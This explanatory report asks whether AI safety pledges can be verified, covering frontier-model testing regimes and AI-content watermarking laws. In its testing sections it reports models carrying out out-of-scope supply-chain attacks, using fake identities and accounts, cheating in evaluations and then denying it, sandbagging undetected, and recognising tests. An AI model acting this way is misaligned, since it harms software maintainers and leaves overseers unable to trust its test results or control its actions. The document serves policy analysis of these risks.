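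The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance. According to Mondaq, though, taking part may be close to compulsory in practice, since a company that refuses risks reputational damage and national security scrutiny.

Outsiders know little about how the scheme works. Days before the White House finalised the framework, Hess's *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026) listed the review process and the definition of a frontier model among the open questions. According to Sherri Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026), the White House announced the final version on 3 August without disclosing its text, testing metrics or start date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still secret on 10 September.

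The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes far more. In 2026 its blog has covered tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and, jointly with the US centre, the Chinese model Kimi K3. Readers cannot tell from the blog which developers refused to let AISI test their models.

| | US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | US scheme of June 2026 | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
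| Who submits models | Major developers with voluntary agreements | Developers of "covered" models that choose to take part | Developers that agree to cooperate, including OpenAI and Anthropic |
| When | Before release, and sometimes after | Up to 30 days before release | Before release for some models, later for others |
| What the public sees | No recent reports | Neither the framework nor the metrics, as of 10 September | Findings on selected models |
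| Can the tester delay a release? | Not under a voluntary agreement | No | Not under a voluntary agreement |

### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, in a simulation that could not affect live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the results. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people build into their own. Astra completed such an attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and zero for the older GPT-5.5.

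Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. AISI then gave explicit instructions that listed the local systems Astra could target and ruled out everything else, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The attack rate therefore depends partly on how Astra interpreted an ambiguous answer, and might have been lower if the answer had been a plain "no".

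AISI had also switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber activity. The 29.2% measures how the underlying model behaved in one difficult situation, not how often Astra would attack someone's software in ordinary use.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. AISI published its own report on 28 September, though the security company Socket had already discussed the finding early that month in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In late September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November.

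The reason OpenAI gave for holding back GPT-6.1 closely resembles the weakness AISI had found in its predecessor. But the explanation quoted by Bloomberg does not mention AISI, and OpenAI had other reasons to worry, including its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. Outsiders can confirm that AISI tested Astra before release and can judge the test by the conditions AISI described, but they can only guess whether the test influenced OpenAI's decisions.

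### What a clean result proves

The limit of about 3/n on the failure rate after n clean runs comes from a short calculation. Suppose a tester runs a model 300 times and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)^300. For a failure rate of 1%, that is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049, or about 5%.

If a model completes about 300 test runs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. A rate just below 1% would still mean about 10,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, the tester would need about three million clean runs.

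The runs must also be independent. If the tester ran each of 30 scenarios ten times, and the model did much the same thing in every repeat, the 300 runs may contain little more information than 30. The limit would then be closer to 10% than to 1%.

More runs do not help if the test leaves out the uses that cause failures. Suppose that 99% of uses resemble the test and never cause a failure. The model fails in 30% of the other 1%, which are of a kind the tester did not think of. The overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses, but the tester would see none of them by running more of the familiar cases.

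Two tests of Astra show how much test conditions matter. OpenAI ran Astra and Sol through a simulation of 54,218 of its own coding tasks. Socket reports 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour by Astra, a rate of about 0.06%, and 73 for Sol. In AISI's simulation, Astra completed attacks more than four times as often as Sol. The tests counted different behaviour in different settings, so both results can be right, even though each on its own would suggest that a different model was safer.

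Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised its safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Is the tested model the one that people use?

A test result applies to one version of a model, with particular safeguards and tools. Developers often change all of these while keeping the model's name. OpenAI warns that its report's scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first launched. A tester with early access may likewise examine a version that the company trains further before release.

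Some differences between the tested and released versions of a model are deliberate. Testers switch off safeguards to learn what the model could do for someone who got past them, since leaving them on might hide a dangerous ability. But this does not show whether the safeguards work, so a thorough evaluation must also test the model with them on.

New products can also make an old test less relevant. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to its safety report to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works continuously has more opportunities to go wrong than a chatbot that answers one question, even if both use the same model.

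A company can make it easier to compare the model that was tested with the one customers use by giving every version its own identifier and stating which one the tester had. Outsiders would still have to trust that customers are getting that version, unless the company could prove cryptographically which model it was running.

### Does the test bring out the model's full ability?

A test may miss a dangerous ability if the tester gives the model too little time, poor tools or badly worded instructions. AISI found that letting an agent use more computing power during a test changed both the agent's measured ability and how fast models appeared to be improving. A company could therefore run a limited test, find nothing and truthfully announce that the model had shown no dangerous ability.

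Even careful testers misjudge what models can do. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. AISI stressed that the results showed the model's minimum ability and that its real ability was probably greater.

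A configuration error by AISI also helped the models. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that it gave them more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login details. Because AISI disclosed the error, readers know that the models started inside the network they broke through.

A model could also deliberately underperform in an evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag tests without the monitors noticing. This does not show that Astra does so unprompted, but it makes a low score weaker evidence of low ability than it would be for a model that could not sandbag undetected.

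Evaluation scores are harder to interpret when models cheat, which AISI defines as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to achieve the goal of a test. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had tested tried to cheat at least sometimes in its cyber evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, their answers often did not acknowledge the cheating.

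Suppose a model solves 40 tasks out of 100 honestly, solves 20 by cheating and fails the rest. Its success rate is 40% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 60% if cheating counts as success, and 50% if the tester leaves out the runs with cheating. Each choice is defensible, because cheating doesn't show that the model could do the task as intended, but finding a way round the rules is also an ability, and possibly a more dangerous one.

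METR ran into this problem in June 2026, when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR gave three values, depending on how it scored cheating, and did not regard them as robust. A company that promised to stop at a certain time horizon would also need to say in advance how it would score cheating, because otherwise it could pick the value that let it continue.

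### Does the model recognise the test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Its rate rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run that Apollo Research and OpenAI studied in 2025.

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it does not detect a test, and never when it does. If it detects 2% of tests, the tester will measure a failure rate of 9.8%. If it detects 20.6%, the measured rate falls to 7.9%, and if it detects all of them, to zero. The model would appear to improve even though its behaviour in ordinary use had not changed.

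Models appear to be recognising tests more often. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra". He expects that future Astra models will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. The increase is worrying, but one comparison between two models is weak evidence for that prediction.

Researchers usually check a model's chain of thought for signs that it is aware of being tested, but a model may recognise a test without writing this down. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. If measured awareness falls in a future model, the reason may be that the model reveals less in its chain of thought.

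Models can pick up many clues about their environment. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed environment and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, identified one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

Testers could make tests more realistic, but this can be dangerous. In the tests described in AISI's *Incident Report*, models had access to the open internet and some safety filters were off. During one test, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which is safer but gives a model one more clue that it is in a simulation.

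A model that believes it is in a simulation might look more dangerous than it is, because it expects no one to be harmed and so attacks more freely. AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its Astra results, so the 29.2% figure could be too high or too low. After reading the transcripts and considering earlier incidents, AISI concluded only that it was "possible" Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

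Testers can partly compensate by basing their scenarios on real incidents. AISI found this valuable for assessing how models behave, but acknowledges that such tests will not reveal kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown.

### A pledge that outsiders could find broken

A company that wanted others to be able to catch it breaking its word could promise something like this:

> We will give AISI access to each new flagship model, with and without its safeguards, at least 30 days before anyone else outside the company can use it. AISI may publish the dates of its access, its methods, the number of runs and the results without our approval. We will release the model only if AISI is 95% confident that it carries out unauthorised attacks in fewer than 1% of runs of an agreed test. If we change the model after the test, we will say so on the day of release and let AISI repeat the test.

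AISI could contradict a false claim about any of these points. If the company released the model 20 days after AISI got access, anyone could compare the dates. The 1% figure means AISI would have to see about 300 runs with no failures, or about 470 with one.

The promise to disclose changes is the weakest part, because outsiders may not notice a small change that the company conceals. A fixed test also gives the company a reason to train its model to pass it. AISI would therefore need to keep some of its scenarios secret and replace them regularly, which would make it harder for others to check its work.

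The model could still be dangerous even if the company kept every part of the promise. Outsiders would know that AISI had tested the model and that it had met the agreed limit, but not how it behaves when it detects that it is not being tested. A company should be able to show that it has kept a testing pledge without anyone taking this as proof that its model is safe.

### Should testing be compulsory?

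A voluntary pledge binds only the companies that make it. Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that governments should require testing. He compared frontier models to aeroplanes, which must pass technical tests because a badly built one can kill many people.

Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model, or deter its release, if it judged the risks unacceptable based on the tests. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

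Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that a technology's effects may be hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. He thought these objections to regulation were decisive in 2023 and 2024, when rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety practices and test results. He now believes the risks are clear enough to justify requiring more than disclosure, mainly because of what Mythos Preview showed about AI and cybersecurity.

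His argument is stronger for cyber risks, where testers have measured models' abilities in detail and companies have reported real break-ins by their models. He writes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI autonomy may not be far behind, so the old objection that rules would be premature still has some force for these. Evaluation awareness and cheating could also lead a regulator to block a safe model or approve a dangerous one.

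Opponents also worry about competitiveness. Trump withdrew an earlier version of his June order amid concerns that it could hold back American AI companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. A compulsory 30-day test could set a developer back a month against rivals in countries without such a rule. But it would stop companies subject to the same law from gaining an advantage over each other by skipping the test, as they can now.

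A government could also abuse the power to block models by favouring companies that please it. Amodei wants to limit this power to the four risks and add protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Reports that the US centre's staff answer informally to the White House make this objection more serious. Courts could review a decision to block a model, but they would need to see the evidence, which is difficult if the tests are classified.

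A law could specify whether and when companies must submit their models and give someone the power to delay a release, but it could not by itself make the tests thorough. The US centre would need far more than $10 million a year to test every frontier model to the standard of AISI's work on Astra, and using private testers would again raise the question of who chooses and pays them.

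## Can a watermarking pledge be checked and enforced?

A pledge to mark AI-generated content is easier to check than a pledge to test a model, because anyone with the right detector can try it on the company's output. Marking became a legal duty in the European Union in August 2026, and authorities there can fine companies that fail to do it. But even if every company that made this pledge keeps it, the public may still be unable to tell whether a particular picture or article came from an AI.

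### A statistical watermark in text

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a way of marking text that researchers still use as a point of comparison. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random from them. The watermark slightly changes the scores:

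1. A program applies a hash function, a fixed rule that scrambles its input into a number, to the previous token.
2. That number sets the starting point of a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
3. The program adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws the next token as usual.

The lists change at every step, so readers see nothing odd. Where two words would do equally well, the model picks the green one more often than it otherwise would. Anyone who knows the hash function and the random number generator can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens without access to the model.

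Human writers also use green tokens, but only by chance. The detector calculates how far the count exceeds what chance would produce:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens in the text, and G is the number of green ones. γ (gamma) is the green list's share of the vocabulary, so γT is the expected number of green tokens in unmarked text. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical amount by which the green count in unmarked text varies by chance. A z of 2 means that the count is two standard deviations above the expected number.

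Suppose a text has 200 tokens, 140 of them green, and γ is 0.5. The expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.07, so

z = (140 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 5.7.

If the scores of unmarked texts follow a normal distribution, about eight in a billion would score this high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at z = 4, which gives a false-alarm rate of 3 in 100,000. Even at that rate, universities that checked ten million human-written essays would wrongly flag about 300.

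Short texts are harder to identify because chance has more influence on a small count. If 70% of the tokens are green, as in the example, a 50-token passage has 35 green tokens and a z of 2.8, below the threshold of 4. A passage would need 100 tokens to reach the threshold.

Predictable text is also hard to watermark. After "Barack", a model will almost always write "Obama", whichever list the word is on. Computer code and famous quotations also leave little choice. If the bonus raises the count to only 110 green tokens out of 200, z is 1.4, and about 8% of unmarked texts would score at least as high by chance.

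Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the watermarking method on about 500 passages of 200 tokens, which a model had written from news-style prompts. They detected the watermark in 98.4% of the passages. Most of the passages they missed had predictable text, and some were copies or near-copies of human text that the model had memorised. They missed none of the least predictable three-quarters of the passages.

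### How far to trust the false-alarm rate

The figure of eight in a billion assumes that each token's chance of being green is independent of the others, which is not quite true of real text because writers repeat themselves. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article about him would gain a green token every time his full name appeared, even if a person wrote it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each pair of tokens only once.

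Later tests found other departures from the bell curve. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) tested two versions of the watermark on 4,000 unmarked texts, and the scores did not follow the curve exactly in either case. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also reports more false alarms than the formula predicts, but in its simulations one cause of the error almost vanished when the vocabulary was large compared with the length of the text.

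*A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) compares the z-test with its own detector. The z-test wrongly flagged between 12 and 56 of 500 texts, depending on the threshold. The paper was promoting a rival method, but its criticism of the formula is fair. Before a university disciplines a student based on a detector's result, it should know how often the detector has wrongly flagged real student essays, rather than rely on a theoretical rate.

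### SynthID and signed metadata

SynthID is a family of watermarks from Google DeepMind. In pictures and sound, it changes pixels or frequencies too slightly for people to notice. According to the Hungarian article *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (Infostart, 2026), detectors can still find the pattern after someone has cropped, resized or compressed the picture.

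SynthID's text watermark also influences word choice, but it uses a knockout tournament instead of a green list. The model generates several candidates for the next token, and the program scores them in each round with a secret key. The finished text contains more high-scoring tokens than chance would produce, and a detector with the key can measure the excess.

Provenance metadata is attached to content without changing it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). When a program that follows the standard creates a picture, it attaches a record of how the picture was made and a hash of the content, and signs both with a private key. Anyone can verify the signature without asking the company that made the picture. Verification fails if somebody has since altered the pixels or the record.

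A valid C2PA signature is therefore much stronger evidence than a high z-score, unless someone has stolen the key or the signer has lied. But the record is easy to lose because it sits alongside the content in the file. Social media platforms often strip metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect users' privacy, according to *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025). A watermark usually lasts longer but carries less information, according to ChannelNews' *AI Act*. It can also help a verifier find the original record after a platform has removed it from the file.

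A company can also store a fingerprint, or compact description, of everything its system produces and compare suspicious files with those fingerprints. YouTube uses this technique to find copyrighted material. The company doesn't have to alter the content, but outsiders can check a file only if the company gives them access to its database.

### Who holds the detector?

The public cannot verify a watermarking pledge if only the developer has a detector. Meta claimed to put an invisible watermark in its AI images, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the company had not shared the model needed to detect the watermark. Reinisch (2026) reports in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that by July 2026 Meta had launched a research demo that helps people find out whether an image came from Meta AI.

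A developer can keep the workings of its watermark detector secret and still let people submit files to it online. Outsiders can then test the detector on files whose origin they know, such as pictures they just generated and photographs they took themselves. They still depend on the developer to keep the service running and to report results honestly when a file might embarrass the developer.

Under the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), users can download a signed copy of a detection result, with the time and a hash of the file. This helps guard against dishonest answers, because users can prove it if the company's detector later gives a different answer for the same file.

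A public detector also helps people who want to evade it, because they can test whether an altered file still triggers it. Someone who knows how a watermark works may be able to add it to a genuine photograph so that viewers dismiss the photograph as fake. The code encourages companies to limit how often people can query a detector, which slows down this kind of testing but also makes large independent studies harder. Companies must therefore give researchers, journalists and several other groups free access with no limit on volume.

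Text detectors are an exception because they are less reliable, and companies may restrict them to verified experts, including fact-checkers and educational organisations, until better methods emerge. The restriction could prevent amateurs from making false accusations, but it could also mean that a university has access to a detector that an accused student cannot use.

### One detector for many companies

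Someone who finds a suspicious picture online usually does not know which company's system might have made it. If every company has its own detector, a careful person has to try them all, and the false alarms add up. Suppose 100 independent detectors each wrongly flag 1% of genuine photographs. The chance that at least one of them flags a particular photograph is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

If each detector has a false-alarm rate of 3 in 100,000, the chance falls to 0.3%. Companies therefore need detectors with very low error rates, or a way to direct people to the right detector.

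Signatories of the code must choose a solution by 2 February 2027. They can put a public "signpost" in their content that indicates which detector to use, adopt a standard way of querying one another's detectors, build a shared detector, or find something comparable. The law firm Freshfields notes that the second draft would have required a publicly readable watermark in audio, images and video, which is only one of the options in the final version.

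Google is already working with other developers, including Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). If many companies adopt the same watermark, a single detector can cover them all, but anyone who finds a weakness in that watermark can use it against all of them.

### Models that users run themselves

A company that runs its model on its own computers controls the program that adds the mark. But anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computer and choose whether to keep the marking on. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested ten image generators on Hugging Face, most of them based on openly available models, and found marks in the output of only two, although the developers of the underlying models often used marks in their own products.

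Researchers, including some at Meta, have developed ways to build a watermark into an image model itself. Users would then have to remove the mark deliberately, whereas now they can leave it out. This would help with careless users and with small app makers who lack the skill to add their own marks, but it would not stop someone determined to remove the mark.

The code requires signatories to prohibit users from tampering with metadata marks, but for models under a free and open-source licence, they need only mention in the documentation that users should leave the marks alone. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video evidence, had argued that the code's second draft needed stronger requirements for open-weight models and public reporting.

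The developer of an open-weight model can still make a verifiable promise that the model, as released, marks its output. Anyone can download the model and check. But the developer cannot honestly promise that everything people make with the model will carry a mark.

### How much can a watermark withstand?

Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that if an editor who knew the lists changed 200 tokens in a text of 1,000 green tokens, z would still be about 6.3, even if those changes weakened the watermark as much as possible. They estimate that an editor would have to change at least about a quarter of a long text to hide the watermark. These figures apply to a strict version that never uses red tokens. In ordinary use a model picks some red tokens, so fewer edits would hide the watermark.

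Infostart is more pessimistic and warns that the watermark's pattern disappears if a user rewrites the text a little. That claim seems too strong for a long text with a few changed words, but probably right for a short text or after a thorough rewrite.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, asked whether any future watermark could solve the problem. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without making the content significantly worse. They proved that no such watermark can exist if two assumptions hold:

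- The attacker can judge whether an altered version is still good.
- The attacker can make changes that often preserve the quality, and a series of such changes can lead to a wide range of other good versions.

The argument works because a watermark can cover only a small share of the good answers to a request. If it covered most of them, it would also flag a lot of human writing. Someone who can move freely among the good answers will therefore eventually reach an unmarked one, even without knowing the secret key. Zhang and colleagues supported the proof with experiments, removing three text watermarks and several image watermarks with only a minor loss of quality.

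How plausible the assumptions are depends on the content. A precise technical document has fewer acceptable versions than a short essay, and an attacker may not notice that a change has introduced a mistake. But Zhang and colleagues expect the assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, since better models are also better at judging quality.

Watermarks can still be useful despite the proof, because many people who share AI content make no effort to hide where it came from. But the proof does mean that a company should not promise a watermark that nobody can remove. Outsiders can test the more modest promise that the mark survives cropping and compression.

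### Keeping the pledge and identifying the content

Suppose 1,000 AI-generated pictures are circulating on a social network. Companies that watermark all their output made 600 of them, and systems that add no watermarks made the other 400. After people edit and share the pictures, 420 still carry a readable watermark. Every company that made a pledge has kept it, but detectors can identify only 42% of the pictures.

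Now suppose the network also has 1,000 genuine photographs, and that no detector flags one by mistake. Of the 1,580 pictures without a readable mark, 580, or 37%, come from an AI. Viewers would be wrong to conclude that a picture without a readable mark is genuine.

To check whether a company keeps its pledge, a tester should collect pictures directly from its products. If 100 randomly chosen pictures all carry the mark, the tester can be 95% confident that the company leaves fewer than about 3% unmarked. The sample must cover every way of using the model, since a company might mark pictures from its website but not those it supplies to other companies' apps. To find out how much AI content people can identify, a researcher would instead need a sample of what circulates online. This is much harder, because the researcher often cannot establish where an unmarked picture came from.

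Forensic detectors try to recognise AI content from unintended traces of the model, without relying on a mark. The code's drafters did not consider these detectors mature enough to meet the legal requirements, so signatories may offer them only as an extra.

### What audits of image generators found

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested the output of 50 image generators before the EU's marking duty took effect. They chose popular systems from Google's search results, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face. They requested at least two pictures from each system, including one of a PhD student and an obvious deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. A few systems refused to depict Trump, so the researchers asked those for a picture of a flood in Maastricht instead. They then searched the pictures for metadata, watermarks and visible labels, and read the systems' documentation and any available code.

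| Type of system | Systems tested | Systems with a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Company uses its own model | 10 | 8 |
| App uses another company's model through an online connection | 15 | 6 |
| System hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| App does not disclose whose model it uses | 15 | 3 |
| Total | 50 | 19 (38%) |

Of the 19 systems that marked their pictures, 14 did so consistently and five marked only some. Twelve used metadata, and five of those followed the C2PA standard. Eight used an invisible watermark, and Google's Gemini used both.

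Visible labels were even rarer. Nine systems added them, but five of these made the label optional or let users remove it, for example by paying for a subscription. Only four systems, or 8%, labelled the deepfake automatically and permanently. Rijsbosch and colleagues suspect that companies avoid visible labels because customers dislike them, not because they are costly or technically difficult.

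Watermarks were often missing when one company used another's model. Several apps ran on models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, whose software includes a watermark, but many of the apps' images had none. A model developer can therefore keep its own watermarking pledge while apps built on its model produce unmarked images.

The study may have missed watermarks that companies neither disclosed nor made detectable, and the researchers had to save some pictures in ways that could have removed metadata. It is still better evidence about marking than the White House scores from Wang and colleagues, because the researchers examined what the systems produced as well as what the companies published. The two studies are compatible because large companies with their own models usually mark their output, which explains the high White House scores, while few of the smaller apps marked theirs.

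Meta labels posts on Facebook and Instagram when it detects a standard mark or users disclose that they used AI. TikTok claims to have tagged more than 3 billion videos, according to Hamit (2026) in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*, but that total does not show how many AI videos it failed to tag. A better test would be to upload files with known marks to each platform, then check which marks remain and whether viewers see a label.

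### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate sound, pictures, video or text to mark the output so that machines can detect it as artificial. A provider is a company that develops an AI system or markets one under its own name. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". This duty covers much more than the 2023 White House pledge, which left out text.

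The EU AI Act's requirement to mark AI-generated content took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline.

Companies and professionals who publish AI content have a separate duty under Article 50, which the Omnibus did not delay. They must put a visible label on deepfakes, and on AI-generated text about matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Hamit reports that checking spelling and grammar does not count as a review. People who use AI only for personal purposes are exempt.

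National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules, alongside the European Commission's AI Office, whose role the Omnibus expanded. They can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and for a large company the higher figure applies. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If the chance of being caught and fined that much were one half, the fine would deter any breach worth less than €300 million to the company.

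This should be enough for most large developers, since marking is cheap and their products are easy to test. Enforcement is harder against small foreign apps. Of the 40 generators that Rijsbosch and colleagues chose from search results and the App Store, only three had a provider in an EU country. Authorities may struggle to find the other providers, let alone collect a fine from them.

Article 50 also applies to AI systems, not to the underlying models, as the law firm Paul Weiss explains. A small company that builds an app on someone else's model must make sure the app's output is marked. A developer that only publishes a model's weights has no such duty, although it may be best placed to build in a robust watermark. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest treating companies that offer ready-to-use access to their models as providers of systems, so they would have to mark the output too.

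Authorities have had little time to enforce the marking duty. The grace period for systems already on the market in August ended only on 2 December, according to *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), a briefing the law firm Loyens & Loeff published two days later.

### What the code of practice adds

The European Commission published the final code on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duty applies to everyone. The Commission and a board of national representatives have confirmed that the code is adequate for demonstrating compliance. Companies that do not sign have to convince the authorities by other means, and each national authority can make its own assessment.

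By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission's list. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Adobe, Amazon, Midjourney, Stability AI and xAI are not on the list, although Rijsbosch and colleagues had found marks in pictures from all of them except Amazon, whose products they did not test.

The code turns the general wording of Article 50 into more specific requirements:

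- Pictures, sound, video and documents such as PDFs must normally have two marks, signed metadata and an invisible watermark. According to IPTC (2026), a body that sets metadata standards for the news industry, only C2PA currently meets the requirements for signed metadata.
- Plain text of more than 200 tokens must have a watermark. It cannot carry metadata, so one mark is enough.
- Companies must offer a free detector. If they replace it, the new one must also recognise content with the old marks.
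- Marks must withstand ordinary changes such as compression and cropping, and companies must also assess how well they resist deliberate attacks.

A company that adds no mark clearly breaks the code, and an outsider can demonstrate this with a few test files. It is much harder to show that a watermark is too weak. The code requires "low error rates" without giving a figure, and there is no recognised benchmark yet, so for now companies test their watermarks against their own standards. Authorities can request the companies' documentation and access to their marking and detection tools, but the public has no such right.

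The 200-token threshold has a similar problem. In the worked example, one text of that length had a z of 5.7, but a predictable one had only 1.4. A company could follow its marking procedure perfectly and still produce many texts that its detector does not recognise. To judge such a company fairly, an authority would have to look at the error rate for different kinds of text.

Signing the code gives a company some protection, but not immunity. The European Commission has announced that it will focus enforcement against signatories on whether they follow the code. The code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law.

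### California and China

The Nation's *EU to enforce AI content labelling rules from August 2* lists China, South Korea, India and some US states among other places that have begun to develop or enforce rules on AI-generated material. California's and China's laws differ from the EU's in what they cover and whom they punish.

| | EU: Article 50(2) | California: AI Transparency Act | China: labelling measures |
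|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Machine-readable marks and a way to detect them | Hidden marks, an optional visible label and a free public detector | Visible labels where the public could be misled, and labels in the metadata |
| Content | Text, pictures, sound, video | Pictures, sound, video | Text, pictures, sound, video, virtual scenes |
| Who must comply | Providers of generative AI systems | Providers with more than a million monthly users | AI services, platforms and users who publish AI content |
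| Start | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | 2 August 2026, after a 2025 amendment delayed it | 1 September 2025 |
| Enforcer | National authorities and the AI Office | The Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsels | The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately | No separate fine; agencies apply existing laws |

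Under the California act, a company that licenses its model to others must require them by contract to keep the hidden marks. If the company learns that a licensee has disabled the marks, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. This rule addresses the loss of marks that Rijsbosch and colleagues found in apps built on other companies' models.

The penalty is low, however. A provider that broke a single requirement every day for a year would owe about $1.8 million (365 × $5,000). That might deter a small company, but it is trivial for a frontier developer, unless a court counts every unmarked picture as a separate violation.

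China also requires platforms where people share content to check the metadata of uploaded files and label those that carry an AI mark. If a platform finds no mark but detects other signs of AI, it must label the content as suspected AI output. Viewers therefore don't have to run a detector, but they do have to trust the platform's judgement.

The EU's code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata. From 1 January 2027, California will require large platforms to show users the provenance data they find in a file and forbid them from knowingly removing it. The state will also bar websites that offer AI models for download from knowingly supplying ones that omit the required marks. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users attach provenance data to genuine photographs, so viewers could verify a real picture instead of guessing that it is real because it has no AI mark.

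## Does fear for their reputation make developers keep their word?

Authorities in the EU can fine a company that fails to mark its AI output, but most safety pledges carry no fine. If breaking one costs a developer anything, the cost usually comes from people who think less of the company and act on it. Four things have to happen first:

1. The breach becomes known.
2. People blame the company for it, and not the industry in general.
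3. Someone the company depends on cares about the breach.
4. That person can take their money or labour elsewhere.

Suppose each of the four steps has a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones have. The chance that all four happen is then 0.5^4, or about 6%. Under the deterrence condition, a company that would gain $100 million from a breach is deterred only if it stands to lose more than $1.6 billion when all four happen.

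Breaches are hard to prove when companies make vague promises and disclose little. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that outsiders didn't know the results of the companies' red-teaming or exactly what the companies had tested for.

The public can also blame a whole industry for one company's failures. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how the American chemical industry lost the public's trust in the 1980s, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. If the public thinks about AI in the same way, a careless developer will share the blame with careful ones.

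### Customers, investors, insurers and governments

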